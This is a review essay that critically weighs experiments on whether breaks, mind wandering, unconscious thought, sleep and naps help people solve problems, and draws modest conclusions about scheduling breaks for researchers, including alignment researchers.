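Gilhooly reports that a break helped participants list unusual uses for an object, whether it came before they started the list or partway through, and that it helped more when it came before. During the break they solved anagrams or did mental rotation, which means imagining how a shape would look if someone turned it. The experimenters also checked whether participants kept thinking about the list during the break. If they had, they should have done worse at the break task than a group that did only that task, but they did no worse.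 Participants who did better at the break task should also have written worse lists afterwards, but the average correlation was slightly positive, at 0.11.

In another experiment, people did not expect to return to the original task, so they had no reason to keep thinking about it, but they still did better after the break. These results make it unlikely that consciously thinking about the problem during the break explains most of the effect. Many people will remember solving a problem in the shower because they were thinking about it, but that is different from what happened in these experiments.

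Gilhooly concludes by elimination that unconscious work is the best explanation, but the list of alternatives may be incomplete. In one experiment, people did mental rotations significantly better during the break than people who did only the rotations. Perhaps working on any task warms people up for the next one. If so, someone who does a few rotations before listing uses for a brick could do better than someone who starts without a warm-up, even if no unconscious work is involved.

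Another experiment varied whether the break task was similar to the problem people had set aside. Breaks helped more when one was verbal and the other spatial. This counts against the explanation that breaks help people forget bad ideas, since a similar task should interfere more with those ideas. It fits the explanation that people keep working on the problem unconsciously, if unconscious work needs the same mental abilities as conscious work. But fatigue could also explain why one kind of break helped more than the other, since solving anagrams could tire someone's verbal abilities just before a verbal task. Fatigue would not explain why either kind was better than no break.

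It is also unclear whether immediate incubation is generally better. In one set of experiments on decisions between several options, people did best when they thought first and took the break afterwards.

Even Poincaré, whose recollections inspired much of the theory of unconscious work, wrote that it never delivers the result of a long calculation. Gilhooly proposes a looser process, in which the goal stays active in memory, too weakly for the person to be aware of it, and activates related ideas. When one of them fits the goal, the two strengthen each other until both become conscious. In support of the first part of this theory, people who had a break before attempting a remote associates problem had the missing word more active in memory, even when they failed to find it. On this account, a break might suggest an idea for a proof, but the researcher would still have to work out whether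 the proof was correct. Gilhooly also says that this theory suits small tasks such as the brick problem, and needs further work before it applies to large real-life problems.

### Looking for unconscious work in the eyes

People's pupils widen when they make a mental effort, so they might also widen during unconscious effort. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* (Macchi, Turco and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a puzzle about three boxes. One box holds two white balls, one holds two black balls, and one holds one of each. The labels have been swapped so that every one is wrong, and the solver has to work out what is in each box by drawing as few balls as possible. One ball is enough, if it comes from the box labelled "black and white". If that ball is white, the box must hold two white balls, and the solver can work out the other two boxes because their labels are also wrong.

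Forty people tried the puzzle for four minutes, and none solved it. They then did single-digit sums for eight minutes and returned to the puzzle, and eleven solved it. Another 42 people did only the sums. Pupils shrank during the sums in that group and among those who never solved the puzzle, as expected when a task becomes routine. The solvers' pupils stayed roughly the same size, which Macchi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the solvers were analysing the puzzle unconsciously.

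It is an ingenious experiment, but I̶t's evidence is thin.

With only eleven solvers, the difference between the groups' trends was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). People who stay alert through eight minutes of dull sums may also be better at puzzles. The solvers completed slightly fewer sums than the others, 211 on average against 219 and 229. That difference could easily be chance, but it could also be because some of them were consciously thinking about the boxes. Nobody worked on the puzzle without a break, and the second attempt had no time limit, so the experiment can't show that the break helped.

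Rewording a problem may also help people who are stuck on it. In an earlier study, 15 per cent of people solved the puzzle as worded above, with the balls first. When the experimenter rewrote it to draw attention to the labels, 60 per cent did. Assuming a normal curve as before, the effect is about d = 1.3, more than four times the average benefit of a break. The experimenter knew the answer and therefore what to emphasise, whereas a researcher with an open problem does not. Still, it may be worth restating a problem before going for a walk.

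### Unconscious thought theory

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a much bolder claim for breaks. Incubation experiments compare a break with no break and keep the working time the same. Dijksterhuis compared several minutes of distraction with several minutes of thinking, and argued that distraction is better for complex decisions. His theory was that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought, so people should take in the facts, do a crossword, and then choose. News organisations passed on the advice to sleep on big decisions.

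In a typical experiment, people read 48 statements about four imaginary cars, twelve about each. One car has the most good features. Half the participants then think about the cars for three minutes while the others do a word puzzle, and everyone picks a car. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62 per cent of the distracted participants chose the best option, compared with 31 per cent of those who had deliberated.

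Other psychologists often failed to find this advantage. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker pooled 17 experiments and found little evidence for it. Supporters replied with a larger meta-analysis and a list of conditions under which the effect should be strongest, such as using a word search rather than an anagram as the distraction. In *The unconscious thought advantage*, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) ran four small experiments that met those conditions and again found no reliable advantage, though women seemed to choose slightly better after distraction and men after deliberation.

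Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then repeated the first of those experiments with 399 students. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after being distracted by a word search. They chose the best option 58.2 per cent of the time after deliberation and 61.9 per cent after distraction, a gap that chance could easily produce. Counting only each student's first choice, the figures were 55.6 and 55.2 per cent. The earlier difference between men and women did not reappear either. The first-choice results were 7.83 times as likely if distraction gave no advantage as if it gave one about as large as its supporters had reported. Someone who had thought those two possibilities equally likely should now give the advantage about an 11 per cent chance.

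The same researchers pooled 61 published comparisons, including their own. Distraction had an average advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from small, imprecise studies. Adding ten hypothetical studies to stand in for missing unfavourable results reduced the average to 0.018. This kind of correction relies on guesses about what is missing, but here it agrees with the large experiment. I don't expect the incubation effect to vanish in the same way, since its average is larger, but the estimates of 0.29 and 0.39 may also be too high.

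The students' behaviour suggests why three minutes of deliberation made so little difference. Those who could stop whenever they liked took only 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues think that most people had already formed an opinion while reading about the cars, and then either remembered it after the puzzle or looked for reasons to keep it. If so, the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious thought. It also provides little evidence about problems that people have tried and failed to solve, and the meta-analysis left out 13 comparisons that used creative tasks. But the replication does remove the best-known evidence that people think better unconsciously. A year later, Gilhooly still cited the supporters' meta-analysis of decisions as evidence for immediate incubation and did not mention the replication, so that part of the case for unconscious work deserves less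 weight.

### From anagrams to research

The most useful finding for researchers is probably that a break helps more after a longer first attempt. This fits several of the explanations, since someone who has worked on a problem for longer has more wrong ideas to forget and knows better which cues are relevant. The results on immediate incubation cast doubt on this, but those experiments used tasks that anyone can understand at once. It may take a week to understand why a proposal for keeping an AI system honest fails, and a break before then is unlikely to help much.

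This favours long blocks with a few breaks over a day split into twelve half-hours, though not strongly, because the experiments compare one break with none rather than a few breaks with many. They also provide little evidence on whether a researcher should stop when stuck or at a fixed time. Segal's participants decided for themselves when they had reached an impasse, but most experimenters set the start of the break in advance. Interrupting a researcher who is developing a promising idea could easily do more harm than good.

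The explanations also have different implications for solitude. If breaks help through unconscious work, a researcher might as well spend them alone, but if they help by changing the context, the best break available could be a conversation with someone from another field, which supplies ideas the researcher would not have had on a walk alone. Seabrook and Dienes's anagram results are better evidence for the context explanation than anything yet offered for unconscious work, so an organisation that protects solitary mornings has some reason to encourage researchers to eat lunch with others.

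Alternating between two problems may also help, because work on one would serve as a break from the other. If Benson-Tilsen is right that a person has room for less than one serious inquiry at a time, the second problem would need to be easy.

Most of these experiments took place in a single sitting, and none lasted for months. The longest break in Segal's experiment was twelve minutes. Nobody has tested whether a researcher's nights and weekends already provide most of the benefit of breaks, or whether returning each morning to the same desk and notes cancels that benefit.

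## Mind wandering during breaks

In Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis, breaks helped more when people filled them with an easy task than with a demanding one. Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by Distraction*, thought this might be because easy tasks let the mind wander. To test this, they asked 145 students to list unusual uses for two everyday objects, with two minutes per object. One group then went straight on to a second round. The other three groups first had a twelve-minute break, during which one group did an easy task, one did a demanding task and one sat quietly. In the second round, everyone listed uses for the same two objects and two new ones.

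In both break tasks, a new digit appeared on a screen every two and a half seconds. In the easy version, students ignored the black digits and said whether the occasional coloured one was odd or even. In the demanding version, a coloured question mark appeared now and then, and students had to say whether the digit before it was odd or even, so they had to remember every digit in case a question mark followed. After the break, all three groups filled in a questionnaire about how often they had thought about things unrelated to the task, such as personal worries or future events.

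Students who did the easy task improved more on the repeated objects than any other group. Neither the demanding task nor sitting quietly was significantly better than no break. No group improved significantly on the new objects, so the easy task apparently did not make students more creative in general. The easy-task group also probably did not improve by planning answers during the break, because the three groups that had a break reported thinking about the uses task about equally often.

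### Did wandering cause the gain?

The students' minds wandered more during the easy task than the demanding one (2.47 versus 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5). Baird and colleagues concluded that simple tasks that let the mind wander may help creative problem solving. But they assigned students to tasks without controlling how much their minds wandered, and the tasks also differed in how much they taxed memory.

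The group that sat quietly doesn't fit their explanation well. Its mind-wandering score was 2.35, not significantly different from that of the easy-task group, yet it didn't improve. Baird and colleagues reply that this comparison is hard to interpret, since people at rest have no task for their minds to wander from. They didn't report whether the students whose minds wandered most during the break improved most. Students who said they often daydreamed in everyday life tended to have more original ideas (a correlation of 0.22), but the correlation was almost the same for the new objects (0.20), which nobody had thought about before the break.

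The difference in mind wandering also seems too small to explain the difference in improvement. If the other three groups improved about equally, the published statistics imply that the easy-task group improved by roughly 0.75 standard deviations more than they did. But its wandering score was only about 0.48 standard deviations higher than the demanding-task group's. For wandering to explain the whole difference in improvement, each additional standard deviation of wandering would have to add about 1.6 standard deviations of improvement, and even if the two were perfectly correlated, it would add only one. The questionnaire may have been too crude to capture the full difference in wandering, and both estimates are imprecise. Still, either something else about the easy task helped or the gain was partly luck.

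Luck is a plausible explanation because each group had only about 36 students and the scoring was volatile. Baird and colleagues averaged the students' percentage improvements, so a student who went from one original idea to two counted as a 100 per cent improvement, while one who went from five to six counted as 20 per cent. A few students with low first-round scores could therefore have changed a group's average substantially.

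### Attempts to repeat the result

In three experiments published in 2016, Bridget Smeekens and Michael Kane measured mind wandering during the break itself, using thought probes that interrupted people at unpredictable moments to ask what they were just thinking about. People who wandered more did not have more creative ideas afterwards. This was true even in the third experiment, the closest to the original, in which people did an easy task between two attempts at the same problem. Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, point out that the probes counted any thought unrelated to the break task as wandering, even deliberate thinking about the creative problem.

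Steindorf and colleagues also found no relationship, using a twelve-minute easy break and both verbal and visual versions of the uses task. *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought* (Preiss, Grau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Steindorf's team also compared breaks interrupted by probes, breaks interrupted by trivia questions and uninterrupted breaks. None of the three was better than no break, so the probes can't have removed the benefit by disrupting mind wandering.

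Murray and colleagues then ran two preregistered online studies with 443 people after exclusions. Unlike the earlier teams, they changed how much people's minds wandered and compared the groups. One group did an easy digit task, and the other had to remember the digit from two steps back. In the first study, 186 people did one of these tasks for fifteen minutes before listing uses for a brick. When probed, people reported thoughts unrelated to the digits 39 per cent of the time in the easy group and 18 per cent in the demanding group. However, raters gave the two groups' ideas almost the same average creativity score on a five-point scale, 2.53 and 2.48.

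Participants in that study had not tried the problem before the break. In the second study, 257 participants first listed uses for a marble or a balloon, had a twelve-minute break, and then listed uses for the same object and a new one. The easy group's minds wandered 44 per cent of the time and the demanding group's 13 per cent, but their average scores on the repeated object were 2.48 and 2.51. Participants whose minds wandered more did no better than those whose minds wandered less.

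Pooling the two comparisons gives the easy task an advantage of d = 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.21, which excludes anything close to the original gain. The gap in mind wandering was also larger than in 2012, at d = 0.81 in the first study and 1.16 in the second, so any benefit from wandering should have been easier to detect. Neither study included a group that worked without a break, so the results don't show that breaks are useless.

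The failures have had little influence on how other researchers use the original. *Inspired by Distraction* had received 914 citations by April 2021, more than half of them since 2017. Smeekens and Kane's paper received 93 in the same four years.

### Two studies from 2025, and puzzles with one answer

Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, asked whether it matters if people notice their minds wandering. They gave 85 adults in China two kinds of problem, unusual uses and remote associates, with about fifteen minutes of an easy task between the first and second attempts. Neither noticed nor unnoticed wandering predicted how much people improved at listing uses. People listed more uses after the break, especially for objects they had already seen. However, the study had no group that worked straight through, so practice could explain the improvement.

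Du and colleagues did find a benefit for some of the remote associates problems. People who noticed their minds wandering more often improved more on easy problems that they had already attempted (a correlation of 0.39). But there were only two easy problems, and the average number solved rose from 0.84 to 0.93, a net gain of about eight correct answers among 85 people. The correlation therefore depends heavily on a few people. On new problems of moderate difficulty, people whose minds wandered more often without their noticing improved less (−0.28). Du and colleagues tested many combinations of problem and type of wandering, so one correlation of that size could be chance.

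Rodriguez-Boerwinkle, Welhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Divergent Thinking, Executive-Control Abilities, and Mind-Wandering*, studied lasting differences between people rather than breaks, measuring mind wandering both during laboratory tasks and in daily life. According to Preiss and colleagues, people whose minds wandered more in the laboratory had more highly creative ideas, after allowing for differences in attention control, but were not more creative overall. Mind wandering in daily life did not predict creativity any better.

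In both studies, people whose minds wandered more did no better overall on divergent thinking tasks. Rodriguez-Boerwinkle and colleagues did find a benefit among the most creative ideas, while Du and colleagues found one only on easy word puzzles. These results don't really conflict, because Du and colleagues counted an idea as original if fewer than a fifth of participants had it, which is too lenient a standard to pick out exceptional ideas. Their participants' minds also wandered at only 13 to 16 per cent of probes, about half the rate in Murray and colleagues' easy groups excluding thoughts about the creativity task, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

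Earlier experiments on puzzles with one answer gave mixed results too. Leszczynski and colleagues, in *Mind wandering simultaneously prolongs reactions and promotes creative incubation*, found that people whose minds wandered more during a break went on to solve more remote associates problems. But the break task contained words related to the problems, and the relationship disappeared when the researchers replaced those words with digits. Perhaps the words had reminded people of the problems, though the second experiment had only 26 participants, too few to rule out a moderate link. Tan and colleagues had people apply two rules to strings of digits without knowing that a hidden pattern gave away the final answer early. Those who discovered the pattern after a break had mind-wandered more during it. Smeekens found no such link for two spatial insight problems, one about rearranging coins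 and the other about fencing in pigs.

### Thought that moves freely

The best defence of the 2012 result is that all of these replications were conceptual. Murray and colleagues used online workers instead of students, told them in advance that they would return to the uses task, and chose a harder version of the demanding task. They also had raters judge the ideas, whereas Baird and colleagues had counted rare answers. Any of these changes could matter, although Murray and colleagues got the same result when they scored the ideas by computer in several other ways.

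A more interesting defence is that researchers have measured the wrong thing. Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019), in *When the Muses Strike*, describe three views of mind wandering. Some psychologists define it as thought unrelated to the task in hand. Others define it as thought that arises and moves spontaneously. A third group doubts that the term has one defining property, and asks researchers to specify which kind they are studying.

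Someone who worries about tomorrow's exam for an entire twelve-minute break illustrates the difference. Those thoughts are unrelated to the digits on the screen, so most experimenters would count them as wandering. But the person has been stuck on one subject, which is almost the opposite of what a solver is supposed to need. Murray and colleagues add that people's unrelated thoughts are often about plans, so they tend to stay on one subject. They recommend asking whether thoughts moved freely rather than what they were about.

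This defence also applies to the original experiment, because Baird and colleagues measured unrelated thought too. If that is the wrong measure, the failed replications provide little evidence about free-moving thought, but the original experiment doesn't support it either.

In *The Shower Effect*, Irving, McGrath and colleagues (2024) measured free-moving thought directly. They suspected that useful ideas need a balance between focused thinking, which limits originality, and random associations, which are rarely productive. A walk or a shower might provide that balance by occupying people just enough to limit where their thoughts go. According to the University of Virginia, participants listed uses for a brick or a paperclip, then watched a three-minute video of either two men folding laundry or the restaurant scene from *When Harry Met Sally*, in which Meg Ryan's character fakes an orgasm.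 Afterwards they listed more uses and reported how freely their thoughts had moved from topic to topic.

In both studies, people whose thoughts wandered more freely came up with more creative ideas, but only if they had watched the film scene. The dull laundry video led to more ideas, or to ideas further removed from the object's usual meaning, but this was unrelated to mind wandering. ScienceAlert reports that in the second experiment, people who knew they would return to the task had more ideas during the laundry video, but less creative ones. They had probably kept working on the problem.

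Irving and colleagues write that wandering "leads to" more creative ideas during engaging activities, but their design can't establish this. They chose which video each person watched but didn't control how freely anyone's thoughts moved. People with many loosely connected ideas may both let their thoughts roam during a video and find unusual uses for a brick. To test whether wandering causes creative ideas, an experimenter would have to make some people's thoughts move more freely than others' during the same activity. The study also isn't a reason to choose engaging breaks over dull ones, since it mainly examined how wandering related to ideas within each video.

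Some evidence suggests that a break can help without increasing mind wandering. Teng and Lien, in *Propensity or diversity?*, compared an easy task with a breathing exercise that keeps attention on the present moment. People who did the breathing exercise were better at listing uses for objects afterward, while those who did the easy task gained nothing from the break. The breathing group's minds wandered less often but in more varied ways. This could support free-moving thought, or it could mean that a calm break works better than a tedious one.

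### Physicists and writers

The evidence closest to real research comes from *When the Muses Strike*. Every evening for two weeks, 45 theoretical physicists and 53 professional writers filled in a survey about their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one, and what they had been doing and thinking about when it came to them. A second study followed another 27 physicists and 60 writers for one week. The researchers sent the ideas back to participants after six months in the first study and three in the second, and asked how creative each had been and how important it had proved.

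About a fifth of the ideas came during mind wandering, 19.9 per cent in the first study and 19.2 per cent in the second. Gable and colleagues counted an idea as mind wandering only if the person was doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something unrelated to the idea. They describe this definition as strict, and it does exclude someone who thinks about a proof in the shower. But it doesn't require the person's thoughts to be roaming. The survey's example of an unrelated activity was paying a bill, so someone who had an idea while concentrating on a bill would count as mind wandering.

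Gable and colleagues put the share at about a fifth for both professions, but it must have been lower among the physicists. Only 19 per cent of the physicists' ideas in the first study, and 12 per cent in the second, came while they were doing something unrelated to work, and not all of those can have met the second condition. For writers, the figures were 35 and 33 per cent. The physicists' figure is more relevant here because conceptual alignment work is probably more like theoretical physics than screenwriting, in that an answer has to be correct and not just interesting.

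People rated the ideas they had while mind wandering about as highly as their other ideas. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings for creativity and importance differed by no more than 0.12 points in either study, and the confidence intervals exclude a difference much larger than 0.4. The change in ratings by the follow-up also did not differ between the two kinds of idea.

Ideas were more likely to come during mind wandering when people had been stuck on the problem. In the first study, 26 per cent of ideas about such problems came during mind wandering, compared with 14 per cent of ideas about problems that were going steadily. In the second, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. This is the finding most favourable to taking breaks, and it held when Gable and colleagues allowed for the possibility that a sudden idea makes people think in retrospect that they were stuck. But people may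 be more likely to stop working on a problem when they are stuck, in which case more of their later ideas about it would come during other activities. About three quarters of the ideas about problems people had been stuck on in the first study, and four fifths in the second, still came while they were working on or thinking about the problem.

Without a control group, the diaries can't show that wandering produced any of these ideas. They also don't record how many hours people spent in each state. Suppose a physicist spends half of each waking day working or thinking about work, and four fifths of the ideas come in that half. Ideas then come four times as often per hour in that half as in the rest of the day. Gable and colleagues accept that wandering may be less efficient than working, and find it notable that ideas come this way at all. That is reasonable, but it gives no reason to swap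 an hour of work for an hour of wandering. To test whether such a swap helps, one would have to assign some physicists longer breaks and see whether they had more good ideas in total.

The diaries also suggest that sudden insights can seem more important at first than they do later. Ideas that felt like an "aha" moment were more likely to have come during mind wandering. In the first study, people initially rated them about one point more important than their other ideas, but about three quarters of that difference had disappeared six months later. In the second study, all of it had disappeared after three months.

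### What an organisation can infer

An organisation has little reason to design breaks around mind wandering. The experiment that made undemanding breaks popular has not held up, and newer work on moderately engaging activities has not yet shown that choosing one leads to better ideas. Researchers might as well spend breaks however they like, especially since some people dislike being left alone with their thoughts. A walk is fine, but nobody should feel obliged to do something dull in the hope of an insight.

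Murray and colleagues compared two digit tasks, so their results don't show that researchers can fill their breaks with demanding work without any downside. Remembering a digit is very different from dealing with a difficult email, which can leave someone preoccupied for an hour.

The diaries support two habits that take little effort. Researchers should have an easy way to write down ideas wherever they are, since some ideas come away from work. They should also revisit an exciting idea after a few days before reorganising a project around it. The diaries don't support shortening protected blocks to allow more mind wandering, because most ideas, including most of those about problems where people were stuck, came while people were working or thinking about the problem.

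## Sleep, naps and quiet rest

Sleep gives researchers a long break from their problems every night. It might do more than an ordinary break, because the sleeping brain seems to replay recent experiences and may reorganise memories as it does so. The best-known evidence for this benefit comes from a single arithmetic task, and experiments with other tasks have often found no benefit.

### A hidden rule in a string of digits

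In the number reduction task, people see a string of eight digits, each of them 1, 4 or 9, and reduce it to one final digit. If two digits are the same, the answer is that digit. If they differ, the answer is the third possible digit, so 1 and 4 give 9. People start with the first two digits of the string, then combine each answer with the next digit. The string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4 works out like this:

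| Step | Digits compared | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 and 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 and 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 and 4 | 9 |

The final answer is 9, the same as the answer to step 2. The two match in every string because the experimenters use only strings whose last three answers mirror the three before them (here 9 1 4, then 4 1 9). They don't tell participants this. Anyone who notices can stop after two steps instead of seven, so a sudden drop in solving time shows when the insight came.

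Ullrich Wagner and colleagues used the task in 2004 to test whether sleep helps people find the rule. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) reviews that experiment and the work that followed. In the 2004 experiment, students solved 90 strings, then up to 300 more after eight hours. Thirteen of the 22 who slept through the night in between found the rule (59 per cent), compared with five of 22 in each of two groups that stayed awake, one during the day and one at night. In two further groups that had no break, five of 20 found it. Eight waking hours away from the task therefore brought no visible benefit, although a delay usually helps a little on other tasks.

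The gap is large, but with only 22 sleepers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 77 per cent. Later results were weaker. In a follow-up by the same group, people slept only three hours between sessions. Nine of 29 found the rule after sleeping early in the night, and five of 26 after sleeping late in the night. Neither rate was significantly higher than in the earlier groups that stayed awake. Verleger and colleagues attribute this to the stress of waking people in the middle of the night. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* (Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues, 2018) reports that another team repeated the original design and found a benefit in young adults but not in older ones. It adds that none of these studies described precautions against experimenters unintentionally giving hints.

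The half-night experiment was meant to show which kind of sleep matters. Slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, comes mostly early in the night, while REM sleep, which has rapid eye movements and the most vivid dreams, comes mostly late. Verleger and colleagues propose that slow-wave sleep turns an unconscious feel for the pattern into conscious knowledge. Before sleeping, 26 people had shown such a feel by responding faster to the predictable answers. But seven of them found the rule after sleep, and so did seven of the 29 who had shown no sign of it. The case for slow-wave sleep depends on splitting the 26 by which half of the night they slept, which gave a barely significant difference (p = 0.046). *Slow-wave sleep as a key player in offline memory processing*, a 2025 review, nevertheless presents the benefit of slow-wave sleep in this task as established.

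### Two nap studies that disagree

Naps are easier to study and more relevant to an office. N1 is the drowsy stage between waking and sleep, and N2 is the somewhat deeper sleep that usually follows. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021) gave 103 people the number task and then a twenty-minute break, during which they reclined in a dark room with their eyes closed. Each person held a light plastic cup, which would fall and wake them as their muscles relaxed. The researchers excluded 16 people who had found the rule before the break, then used brain recordings to sort the rest by how deeply they had slept. People in the N1 group had spent little more than a minute in that stage, yet 83 per cent of them found the rule.

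In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments in a perceptual insight task*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) preregistered the prediction that N1 would again help and N2 would not. They copied the break, including the cup, but changed the task. Participants saw clouds of moving dots and learned from feedback which of two buttons to press for each direction of movement. The movement was often very hard to see. After 350 trials, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the right button, but nobody told the participants this. Löwe and colleagues tested 90 people and analysed 68, excluding those who had noticed the colour rule before the nap or whose recordings were too poor.

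| Deepest stage during the break | Found the number rule (Lacaux and colleagues) | Found the colour rule (Löwe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Awake throughout | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| N2 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The results for N2 are almost opposite. The tasks might explain this. The number task requires arithmetic and contains the hidden rule from the start, while the dots task has a simpler rule that appears only later. Löwe and colleagues say they don't know why the findings diverge. The difference could also be due to chance, because the N2 group in the first study had only 14 people, and the second study's advantage for N2 over staying awake was not the result its authors had predicted. That advantage (p = 0.038) would no longer be significant after a standard correction for comparing three pairs of groups.

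The studies agree better if one ignores the sleep stages. In the first study, 58 per cent of people who slept at all found the rule, compared with 31 per cent of those who stayed awake. In the second, the figures were 76 and 56 per cent. The comparison was unplanned, and neither team randomly assigned people to sleep or stay awake. People who doze off in a laboratory chair may be more relaxed than those who don't, or may have approached the task differently. Lacaux and colleagues note that only three of the 16 people who found the rule before the break went on to reach N1 without N2. People who are good at such puzzles therefore don't seem especially prone to light napping, but 16 people are too few to settle this.

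In the first study, the insight came after an average of 94 further strings, roughly half an hour after waking, so people still had to return to the material to benefit from the nap. Those who reported dreamlike images of the task while dozing were no more likely to find the rule.

### Puzzles that sleep has not helped to solve

Schönauer and colleagues used problems closer to what most people mean by insight. They showed 77 people ten video clips of magic tricks and asked how each trick worked. They also gave them three classic puzzles, including joining nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Two groups had a three-hour break between attempts, either asleep or awake with magazines and board games. The other two slept or stayed awake first, then made both attempts without a break. The experimenters left the room and gave all instructions on screen or paper to avoid giving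 hints.

On the second attempt, people who had slept during the break solved 19 per cent of the tricks they had missed, and those who had stayed awake solved 22 per cent. The two groups without a break solved 20 and 21 per cent. Sleep made no significant difference on the classic puzzles either. The experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about d = 0.67. It had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.29, the average benefit of a break in Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis. Participants also had only a minute for each classic puzzle on the first attempt, so many may not have reached an impasse.

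In 2026 two teams studied REM sleep more closely. Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, asked people in France to solve a riddle about how Zoe could throw a stone that lands in the sky. The answer is that she is playing hopscotch, and French children call the last part of the diagram the sky. Before and after a 90-minute break, participants rated how closely 190 pairs of words connected with the riddle were related. Compared with people who stayed awake, those whose naps included REM sleep rated distantly related words as more closely connected after the break than before. But only five of the 44 people in the REM group solved the riddle, compared with one of the 20 who napped without REM sleep and four of the 20 who stayed awake and worked on a jigsaw puzzle. The study gives no sign that REM sleep helped people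 solve the riddle, though with only ten solvers it can't rule out a modest benefit.

Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, tried to steer the dreams of 20 people, most of whom often realised while asleep that they were dreaming. Each unsolved puzzle had its own soundtrack, and the experimenters played half of the soundtracks during REM sleep. The sounds made people dream more about the matching puzzles. The next morning, people solved 30 per cent of those puzzles and 22 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A benefit appeared only among the 12 people whose dreams had followed the sounds, and the researchers picked out this group afterwards. Deliberate effort in a dream seems to have helped little, since people solved only one of the nine puzzles they had dreamed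 about while aware that they were dreaming.

### Patterns versus new ways of seeing a problem

Together, these experiments suggest that sleep helps people detect hidden regularities but doesn't help them restructure a problem, that is, find a different way to represent it. A plausible partial explanation is that the brain replays events in compressed form during slow-wave sleep, as Lerner and Gluck (2022) propose in *Sleep Facilitates Extraction of Temporal Regularities With Varying Timescales*. Events that happened some time apart would then come close enough together for the brain to link them. This fits the number task, where several seconds can separate the second answer from the last, better than the dots task, where colour and movement appear at the same moment.

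There are exceptions on both sides. *No evidence for a preferential role of sleep in episodic memory abstraction* (2022) reports that sleep was no better than waking time for drawing general knowledge from separate memories. It also notes that experiments using the same type of task tend to agree, while results differ between types. Sleep does seem to help with some puzzles that require restructuring. Schönauer and colleagues describe a study in which a nap helped people pass a level of a logical video game where they had got stuck, although the study did not report how well the groups had played beforehand.

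The best counterexample is an earlier experiment by Kristin Sanders and colleagues. According to Scientific American, about 60 people each left six puzzles unsolved in the evening, and a device played the music paired with three of them during slow-wave sleep. Konkoly and colleagues report that people later solved 32 per cent of the puzzles whose music had played and 21 per cent of the others. Because everyone slept, the experiment shows that prompting the sleeping brain can help, but it doesn't show that an ordinary night's sleep does. Still, it is hard to see how the music could have worked if sleep never helped people with such puzzles.

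Bieth and colleagues suggest a narrower explanation, that sleep helps mostly when people have already met the solution in some form. In the number task, the rule appears in every string. They also cite a study in which REM sleep helped people with remote associates problems only if the answers had appeared in an earlier, seemingly unrelated task. This explanation probably fits the evidence best, though Sanders's puzzles are an exception. The studies also differ in other ways that could matter. Wagner's participants slept all night, while those given riddles and magic tricks took naps. Konkoly and colleagues also suspect that ten or more problems at once are too many to incubate. A better test would randomly assign people to sleep or stay awake and give everyone both kinds of problem.

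For alignment research, the distinction matters more than the choice between N1 and N2. A researcher who has read two hundred records of a model's behaviour may have seen a pattern without noticing it, much like a participant in the number task. But if the question is what it would mean for an AI system to be honest, the researcher has probably not seen the answer in any form. So sleep probably helps empirical researchers more than the conceptual researchers who most often ask for protected time.

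### Resting without sleeping

Lacaux and colleagues cite an experiment by Craig and colleagues in which ten minutes of quiet rest in a dimly lit room more than doubled the number of people who found the number rule, compared with ten minutes of waking activity. Lacaux and colleagues suspect that some of the resting participants briefly fell asleep, but nobody checked whether they did.

Other results are less encouraging for quiet rest. In the two nap studies, 31 and 56 per cent of the people who rested but stayed awake found the rule, only slightly more than the 25 and 49.5 per cent in earlier experiments with the same tasks and no break. Sitting quietly gave no significant benefit in Baird and colleagues' study of unusual uses. Quiet rest may still be pleasant, but there is little reason to prefer it to lunch with a colleague.

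### Nap rooms, late evenings and overnight breaks

An organisation can offer people a nap but can't make them fall asleep, so the relevant figure is the success rate among everyone given the chance to nap, whether or not they slept. That rate was 43 per cent in Lacaux and colleagues' study and 71 per cent in Löwe and colleagues', each roughly 20 percentage points higher than in the earlier experiments without a break. This measure avoids sorting people by how they slept, but the comparison groups come from different experiments. Conditions were also unusually favourable for falling asleep. Both teams asked participants to sleep about 30 per cent less than usual the night before, and Lacaux and colleagues chose people who fell asleep easily.

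A nap room is therefore a reasonable convenience for people who like to nap, but an organisation shouldn't expect it to produce conceptual breakthroughs. The later study found no benefit from N1, so there is no good reason to buy a device that wakes people in that stage. The plastic cup is also untested, because neither study included a group that napped without one. People who nap should leave time to return to the same material afterwards, probably at least half an hour.

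These experiments don't support losing sleep to work late. Only 14 of the 55 people who slept for three hours between sessions found the number rule, compared with 13 of the 22 who slept all night. These figures come from two different experiments, and the full-night result may have been lucky, but even if it was, the figures don't favour a short night. Wagner's successful group worked in the evening and then slept normally, but nobody compared them with people who had worked in the morning and slept that night.

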